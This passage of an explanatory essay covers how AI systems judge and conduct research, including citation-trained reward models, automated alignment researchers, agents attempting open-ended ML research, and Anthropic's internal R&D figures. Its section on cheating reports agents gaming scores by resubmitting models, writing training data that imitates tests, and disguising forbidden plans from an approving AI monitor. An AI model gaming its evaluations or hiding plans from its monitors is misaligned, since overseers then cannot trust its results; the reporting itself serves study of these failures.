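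The larger version of Scientific Judge got 82.7 percent of the pairs in the main test right, up from 69.7 percent before training. GPT-5.4, a much more general model, scored 81.6 percent. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order of the two was reversed, so random guessing would have scored 25 percent.

The judgement also carried over to new material. Scientific Judge scored 83.1 percent on papers from 2025, published after its training papers. It predicted with 88.5 percent accuracy which of two conference submissions had received better review scores. A version trained only on computer science also improved at judging physics and mathematics. To check that the model was not just recognising famous authors or popular topics, Tong and colleagues tested it on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about similar topics. Training still improved its accuracy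 by 8 to 12 percentage points.

These results show that a model can predict citations, but not that it predicts them better than scientists do, because Tong and colleagues compared it only with other models. The results also don't show that it can recognise good science. In one example from the paper, Scientific Judge correctly chooses a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data, after considering publication dates, the relevance of the topics and "citation momentum". These are sensible considerations for forecasting citations, but some have nothing to do with whether the paper is right. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first.

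Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's abstract and proposes several ideas for follow-up research. Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For example, an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71.

After training, Scientific Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. When Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with an ordinary language model that had not been trained on citations, the win rate was still 73.0 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on what Scientific Judge had learned from citations. Three other language models judged which ideas were better, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

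### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how often research ideas that look good on paper fail in practice. In an earlier study of ideas for research on prompting language models, reviewers had preferred those from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those from human experts. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea at random from a topic they knew. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without being told which. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper about the results. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects.

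| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. One reason is that the first reviewers had often assumed the proposed method would work, whereas the second group could see the results. The AI agent also tended to propose studies that were too expensive. In six projects, the researchers had to replace human evaluators with automatic ones, though the results were much the same when those projects were excluded.

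The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study provides much stronger evidence that the reviewers had overestimated the AI ideas than that human ideas are better. It also covers only one narrow kind of research, and it used a model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

The most worrying result for anyone hoping to train a model on reviewers' opinions is that the scores before and after were almost unrelated. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. These estimates are rough, and by a standard calculation for samples of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.57 for the human ideas and 0.32 for the AI ideas. Disagreement among reviewers also makes such correlations look weaker than they are. But if the early opinions had been a very good guide, the study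 should have shown at least some sign of it.

### How much an imperfect score helps

A score does not have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas but can carry out only one, and that the true values of the ideas follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If the laboratory had a perfect score, it would choose the best idea, which would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread.)

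Now suppose the laboratory has only a proxy whose correlation with true value is 0.5. If the two are jointly normal, an idea that scores x standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected true value of 0.5x. The top-scoring idea is about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy, so its expected true value is about 1.25. That is half of what a perfect proxy would achieve, but choosing at random would give 0 on average.

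Si and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas, at which the benefit would be only 0.4. With a correlation of −0.09, choosing the highest-scoring idea would be slightly worse than choosing at random.

Under these assumptions, considering more ideas always helps, but each additional idea helps less. With a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring of 10,000 ideas would have a true value of about 1.9 on average. The laboratory would need about two million ideas to do as well as it could with 100 ideas and a score that perfectly tracked true value.

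Harder optimisation becomes harmful when the highest scores come mainly from mistakes. Suppose one idea in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that earns it an enormous score, although it is no better than average. Among 100 ideas, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one has the flaw, so the expected value of the chosen idea falls only from 1.25 to about 1.1. Among 10,000 ideas, at least one almost certainly has the flaw, so the laboratory will nearly always choose a flawed idea, and the expected value falls to about 0.

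Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it changes the ideas as well as choosing among them. If flawed ideas get high rewards, the model learns to produce more of them. A correlation measured on ideas written by people may then no longer hold for the model's ideas. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and a developer who looks only at the proxy will see the scores keep rising.

### Judging the work instead of the idea

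One way to get a better score is to judge research after someone has done it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) did this with an AI agent called Faraday. They removed 310 figures from 100 published papers on machine learning and its use in science. For each figure, Faraday read the rest of the paper and had an hour to run an experiment to reproduce the missing results. It had only a seventh of one computer chip, so it often had to design a smaller experiment than the original.

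There is no simple way to check whether a small experiment is a fair version of a large one. Instead, a language model wrote a rubric, or marking guide, for each task. Another model, GPT-5.5, inspected the agent's code and results and used the rubric to mark five things:

- how closely the figure matched the original
- whether the results supported the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tested what the paper described
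- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether the agent had been honest

The reward was the average mark. Faraday had no access to the rubric, which made it harder to get high marks without doing the work.

Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, but it can delegate coding to GPT-5.5. After training, it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60 percent of the tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. In one task, the original experiment tested whether skills an agent learned while exploring would help it with new problems. Claude's best attempt gave the agent ready-made skills, whereas Faraday made the agent learn them first.

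The same kind of judge scored Faraday in training and in the final evaluation, so Faraday had an advantage over models that had not trained to satisfy it. Falck and colleagues therefore asked experts, who had doctorates or were studying for them, to rank some of the attempts. Two experts put a pair of attempts in the same order about 65 percent of the time (a rank correlation of 0.30), and an expert and the judge did so about 60 percent of the time (0.19). Two runs of the judge agreed more often, about 83 percent of the time. These cases were unusually difficult because Falck and colleagues chose ones on which two versions of the judge disagreed.

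In another test, experts compared attempts in 41 cases where the judge had already put Faraday far ahead. They preferred Faraday's attempt to both of its rivals' in 29 of them. Falck and colleagues say the test cannot show whether people would prefer Faraday on average. It does show that training against the judge produced at least some work that experts also thought was better.

Replication is also easier to judge than original research, because it can be compared with the published result. Falck and colleagues tried 20 tasks that changed the data or the claim, and the judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 in 19 of them. They caution that they had not checked the judge against people on such tasks.

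### Waiting to see what a field does

Another way to judge a research question is to see whether scientists later take it up. Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, tried this for the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system, with a system that used only papers and data from before 2021. A language model extracted claims from the papers, and a simple program looked for pairs that might conflict. A human reviewer checked the 16 most promising pairs and found only one real contradiction, in which two teams had measured the winds on the same planet and obtained about 8 and 1.7 kilometres per second.

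The system produced ten research questions from this and other weak points in the evidence. A language model then compared the questions with papers published between 2021 and 2026. It classified two as answered, seven as partly addressed, and one as still open but under active study. One of the answered questions was whether a planet had as little water as a 2017 paper claimed. Later analyses found a normal amount.

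This kind of test measures what scientists did, not just what they said, but Mao's version is not very demanding. He did not compare the ten questions with others, such as questions picked at random from the same papers. Astronomers have studied these planets intensively, so almost any reasonable question about them might have been partly addressed within five years.

Hindsight could also have helped. The papers stopped in 2020, but the language model that worded the questions had almost certainly been trained on later ones, and a person edited the questions in 2026. One question asks whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions made before its launch. The telescope was launched in December 2021, so nobody would have worded the question that way in 2020.

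Five years may also be too short to show what an idea is worth. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports on a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads a Google DeepMind team working on open-ended discovery. She points out that the vacuum tube was invented to amplify radio signals and only later made early electronic computers possible. Anyone trying to build a computer would have had no reason to reward work on radio. Raileanu suggests keeping a varied collection of ideas, including some with no obvious use yet, and letting a language model judge which are interesting. She describes this as a stopgap, because nobody knows how to measure novelty or taste directly.

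### Learning from many measurements

In 2025 David Silver, lead author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed relying much less on human opinion. They want AI agents to learn mainly from "grounded" signals, which are measurable effects of an agent's actions in the world. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical response, quotes their suggestion for turning these signals into a reward. A neural network would adjust the reward to suit what the user wants, based on the agent's interactions with its user and surroundings.

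This could help in the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries charged atoms inside some new types of battery. Bisht and colleagues point out that researchers tend to optimise how well the material conducts, because that is easy to calculate. But a useful electrolyte must also be stable and practical to manufacture, and should preferably be recyclable. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, measurements of all these properties could contribute to the reward. If the researchers complained that the samples kept cracking, the network could give more weight to durability.

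This would help when a proxy leaves out something important, as long as someone can measure what is missing. It would also give AI feedback that doesn't come from scientists' opinions, which it would need to become better than scientists. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

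But somebody still has to decide how much each signal matters. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on the proposal, asks which observations should become rewards and which should take priority when two conflict. Silver and Sutton do not explain how the network would settle this. Kuhn found much the same problem with accuracy, simplicity and his other criteria. A user's reactions could provide the weights, but the system would then depend on human judgement again. It would still need far fewer human verdicts than one that needs a verdict on every idea, because each verdict could guide many experiments.

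### Whether AI narrows the range of ideas

If scientists all consult AI models with similar tastes, their field could lose the variety of judgement that Kuhn valued. Bisht and colleagues tested how similar the models are by asking 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. Each model gave ten answers per paper, and a program measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

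Asking several companies' models instead of one added little variety to the answers. For the materials papers, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for answers from different companies' models. For biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Bisht and colleagues also estimated that, in materials science, ten answers from one model amounted to 2.9 truly different hypotheses, while one answer from each of ten models amounted to only 3.6.

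Bisht and colleagues think one cause is training on human preferences, which rewards answers that most people find familiar. Earlier research found that such training reduces variety. Their own experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because it did not compare the same models before and after preference training. It also did not include human scientists, whose ideas about the same paper might have been similar too.

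The survey by Bao and colleagues found more mixed results. Models that do not reason before answering gave very similar hypotheses, but reasoning models explored a wider range. Bao and colleagues could not tell whether that range was wider or narrower than the scientists' own. All the models did worse than scientists in another respect, because they less often proposed a null hypothesis, for instance that a drug has no effect. Journals publish few null results, so the models had few to learn from, and a system that learns from published science will tend to have the same gaps.

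Developers could try to train for variety. Bisht and colleagues suggest methods that preserve the full spread of experts' opinions instead of averaging them. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) is about modelling the taste of individual scientists. If that works, developers could give each agent a different scientist's preferences. This would preserve some disagreement, but it would not show which scientist was right.

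*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects the range of research. According to Physics World, it covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six sciences. A language model identified which papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that AI use was also associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

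Most of this period came before ChatGPT, so the study is mainly about specialised programs for tasks such as analysing data. It provides little evidence about AI systems that choose their own research questions. But it shows that individual scientists can gain from a tool while their field studies a narrower range of topics. This change would have counted as a success under a reward based on citations.

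The study is observational, meaning the researchers recorded who used AI but did not choose who would use it. With so many papers, they can be confident that the differences are not due to chance. They can also compare scientists of the same age or in the same field. But they cannot rule out every other explanation. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and would have published more than others even without it. The narrowing might also have happened anyway, if scientists were already moving towards topics with a lot of data and then found AI useful there. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the project, says only that AI adoption "is associated with" the contraction.

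Bao and colleagues examined about 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences and found that the share with no null results had been falling for years. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, that share rose in both fields, and it rose more in medicine, where scientists use AI more. This pattern makes it more plausible that AI was the cause. But the COVID-19 pandemic also changed medical research in those years, and two fields are too few to separate its effects from those of AI.

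A randomised experiment would be much more informative. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, so they needed only 43 projects to show that AI ideas lost more of their appeal than human ideas when researchers carried them out. Funders could similarly give AI tools to a random selection of laboratories and compare the range of topics those laboratories study over the next few years with the range studied by the others.

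## Machine-learning research done by AI agents

Funders would have to wait years to see how AI tools change the work of whole laboratories, but machine learning can provide evidence sooner because it is the empirical science that most resembles a game. Researchers usually have to try a new training method to find out whether it helps. The experiment runs on a computer, may take only minutes, and often produces a number, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. AI agents can therefore run the whole experiment themselves, much as AlphaEvolve writes, runs and scores its own code. If AI agents can improve results in any empirical science by working to raise a score, they should be able to do it first in machine learning.

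### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

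Anthropic warns against reading too much into the speed-up figure of 52, because the possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. The company also doesn't report what people could achieve in a week or a month. But every model took the same test, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved at this kind of work.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents a harder problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60 percent and the strong model 80 percent, a method that reached 70 percent would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97 percent.

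The agents worked for 800 hours, about as long as two people work in ten weeks, and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

### Automated alignment researchers and 28 people

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could do some of this research. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, such as deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and revealing private information.

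For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so it could not change the explanation afterwards. It then had about 30 minutes on one computer chip to train a small model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests, whose questions the agents never saw.

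The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that achieved 100 percent on one of two tests and nothing on the other would get 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50 percent, so the agents had to improve on every test. A significant fall in the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions disqualified the method.

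The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. In each case, the leading method also improved the model's score on a hidden test that the agents had not been told about. Methods chosen using this hidden test also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But when the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Using several different tests as proxies seems to have made Goodhart's law less of a problem here.

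Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 per hour in language-model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 per hour.

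This comparison gave the agents a large advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had to submit their ideas untested, whereas the agents could see each result and improve the next method. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts per failure, compared with about four human ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the test results without damaging the model's other abilities, but the people had no chance to notice and repair the damage. The study shows that fast trial and error beats a day of thinking on problems like these, but not which side would win if both could experiment.

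However, the agents did not seem to need human ideas. They did about as well in 30 further runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. They mostly chose well-known directions. Of their methods for reducing agreement with false beliefs, 98 percent trained the model on its own better answers, an approach from earlier research. When Chen and colleagues added a language model that rejected unoriginal proposals, the agents came up with more novel methods that scored at least as well. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on one failure and worse on another.

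In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 used the same audit to guide its search, so its score is less convincing than one on an unfamiliar test would be.

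### Cheating and lucky scores

Agents that optimise a research score can also learn to raise it without doing better research. Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. Some of the 39 involved more than one kind:

- In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
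- In 10 cases, an agent wrote training data that imitated a test.
- In 8 cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI program that had to approve it.

Resubmitting works because test scores vary by chance. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten scores for the same model will be about 3 points too high on average. An honest search has a similar problem, because the top scorer among 150 equally good methods would look about 5 points better than it was. Researchers can correct for this by testing the winner again on new questions, as Chen and colleagues did.

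None of the 39 methods became a reported result, and only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure. But another copy of Claude checked for cheating, so the count leaves out any it missed. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

Even a small amount of cheating can make a measurement hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three.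 Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success, so whether it reaches the 50 percent threshold depends on how cheating is scored.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation produces both discoveries and exploits. A system that tries whatever raises its score may discover a new method or exploit a fault in the test. If developers forbade every unusual method, they would lose many of the discoveries too.

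Chen and colleagues could compare every method using tests they had chosen in advance, but much alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could make systematic errors in this research that neither people nor other agents notice, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe.

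### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a score. They used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The first question was about the personas language models can adopt and how far developers can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed, since such changes can make its predictions unreliable.

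An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. Unlike Faraday, which had a published paper to replicate, it had to decide what to test and what would count as an answer. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and access to powerful chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the one on changing data scored 1 ("strong reject"). The authors gave several reasons:

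- The agents relied on small datasets that they had picked by hand or created artificially, and did not justify their choices. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called the choices "bizarre, and hard to understand".
- Their conclusions went beyond the evidence. The agent working on the second question tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".
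- The papers added too little to earlier research.
- The writing was so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

The agents did all the engineering without help, except that Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one fault in the agents' scaffold. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. When asked before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

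The agents struggled once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent used weak tests to reject six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time writing about why they had failed. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

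Another AI model reviewed the agents' drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and did not start again with a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that had reviewed their early drafts favorably.

If AI reviewers can recognise good research better than agents can produce it, developers could use the reviews as a training reward. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that their study cannot test it. Both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good at judging research.

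To check whether the model or the scaffold had caused the first agent's mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. It made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. It improved on the first agent in one way, by finding and using a dataset in which the change had really happened.

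Two questions are far too few to show what agents can do in general. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to overstate their negative results.

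The study also lacks a human comparison. The original researchers spent months on their questions, and nobody tested what other people could do in six days. Top conferences also reject most papers written by humans. But lack of time does not explain why the agents stopped exploring so early, and the graders objected more to which experiments the agents chose than to how many they ran.

### One workshop paper out of three

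The AI Scientist, the program that Battleday and Gershman treated as a partial exception, has done better with reviewers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, report that it also writes up its results as complete papers. They submitted three of these papers to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning at the 2025 ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones.

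One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average above the acceptance threshold. The workshop's organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if Yamada and colleagues had not withdrawn it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper. The other two papers were not good enough to be accepted. People had selected the most promising ideas and drafts but had not edited them.

The workshop accepted 70 percent of its submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70 percent chance of acceptance, about two would get in on average, and the chance of at least one getting in would be 97 percent. One acceptance out of three is therefore no evidence that the AI Scientist was better than the people who usually submit to such a workshop. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

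Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Reviewers also do not have to check every technical detail. The workshop result shows that an AI system could write a paper that three reviewers thought worth presenting, but not that the finding was important or that other researchers would use it.

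Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer, which might seem to provide the single measure of success that science lacks. They checked its decisions on 2025 conference papers against the actual decisions, and compared the result with an earlier study of human reviewers.

| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers wrongly rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Bad papers wrongly accepted | 52% | 17% |
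| Average accuracy on the two groups | 66% | 66% |

"Good" and "bad" here mean only that the conference accepted or rejected the paper. The automated reviewer and the human reviewers have the same average accuracy across the two groups, but they make opposite mistakes. Across all papers, the automated reviewer was right 63 percent of the time and the human reviewers 73 percent. A system trained to score well with this automated reviewer could be rewarded for many papers that a conference would reject. Yamada and colleagues used the same reviewer to show that newer language models write better papers, so some of that improvement may be in features that the automated reviewer scores highly but people do not.

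### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies can see much more of this work than outsiders can, and Anthropic has published a measure of it. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy rated the AI's part in them from 0 (none) to 5 (fully autonomous).

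At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction, but no area reached level 5.

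The figure describes who does the work, not how valuable the results are. A company could hand over many routine tasks to AI while people kept the few decisions that determine whether a new model succeeds. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

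Staff estimates also have problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

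Anthropic's progress has sped up less than these figures might suggest. The company reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both findings may be true, because a recent doubling would not yet be sustained. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He also said that Anthropic had removed a lot of information from METR's report, so outsiders cannot fully check its conclusion.

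A large speed-up in some tasks can produce a much smaller one overall. Suppose choosing experiments and judging the results takes people 20 percent of a project's time, and AI makes the other 80 percent ten times faster. The project then takes 20 + 8 = 28 percent of its original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

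The remaining human share would shrink if AI became better at choosing experiments. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Several Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

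But Anthropic had picked these moments because the person chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent suggests that the models' judgement is improving, though one copy of Claude may also favour another's suggestions. It does not show that Claude chooses better than researchers.

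Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good judgement about what to study. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make models larger, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions like theirs. They cite an economic analysis in which Cunningham and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI sped up only a narrow set of research skills, and call for more data on how AI compares with human researchers across the full range. If small, measurable improvements account for most progress in machine learning, agents could speed up the field considerably even if its conferences still reject their papers.

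## Results from physical laboratories

Unlike machine-learning experiments, most experiments in biology and chemistry cannot run entirely on a computer. Someone has to grow cells or heat powders, measure what happens and interpret the measurements. AI has contributed to published results in both fields. How much credit it deserves depends on who chose the problem, who set the criterion for success, who did the experiments and who interpreted the results.

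### Adam and the genes of yeast

In 2009 a group led by Ross King, then at Aberystwyth University, presented Adam, a laboratory robot with its own reasoning program. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by repeatedly forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments.

King's group used Adam to look for the genes that produce certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) in baker's yeast. Biologists knew yeast must have these enzymes because it carries out the reactions, but they had not identified the genes. Adam looked up genes that make the same enzymes in other organisms, searched for similar genes in yeast, and hypothesized that each match makes the enzyme in yeast too. If a hypothesis is right, yeast without that gene should grow differently when given a nutrient linked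 to the reaction. Adam chose the strains and nutrients, grew the yeast, measured its growth at least every half hour, and used statistics to decide whether the gene made a difference. It could start more than a thousand experiments a day.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and King's group reported that it had confirmed 12 new hypotheses. The group checked three of the genes by hand. They also found strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses in earlier papers, and this evidence was missing from Adam's database. They called the new knowledge modest but not trivial.

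In a test King's group published in 2004, an earlier version of the system chose experiments about as well as people did. It prioritized cheap experiments that would rule out many hypotheses. If 16 genes are equally likely, experiments that each rule out half of the remaining genes find the right one in four steps, whereas testing them one by one could take 15.

Adam ran the experiments and made the first interpretation of the results itself, but people had chosen the problem and written the model of yeast's chemistry that it reasoned with. Every hypothesis had the same form, that a certain gene makes a certain enzyme. King says that inventing concepts the designers did not specify is still unsolved for machines.

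### Searching for a better material or protein

King's second robot, Eve, searched for new drugs, using machine learning to choose which compounds to test next based on the results so far. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's "self-driving" laboratories, in which a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one.

In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool showed how well a laboratory robot can work when the target is clear. The goal was to find a mixture that uses light to produce hydrogen from water, and success was measured by the amount of hydrogen. A robot arm on wheels moved around an ordinary laboratory, mixing ingredients and measuring the gas. In eight days it ran 688 experiments in a search space of about 98 million possible mixtures and found one six times as active as the starting recipe. People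 had chosen the ingredients, and the program that selected the experiments contained no theory of why one mixture worked better than another.

Language models can now do some of this design work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work this way. Anthropic chose 15 targets and gave Claude its initial instructions, and two outside laboratories tested the designs. More than 20 percent of the designs by the Claude models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 worked, though the rate for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90 percent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets but notes that the main figures come from Anthropic itself.

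A laboratory can test many designs for each target, so most can fail without much harm. If each design has a 20 percent chance of working, ten designs give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic chose mostly well-studied targets so that it could compare Claude's results with published ones, but this means Claude's training data may describe successful designs. A protein that binds to its target is also a long way from being a safe and effective drug.

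### The A-Lab's new materials

A laboratory can also meet its own criterion without achieving what the criterion was meant to measure. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, announced its first results in November 2023, on the same day as GNoME's. In 17 days, it had apparently made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

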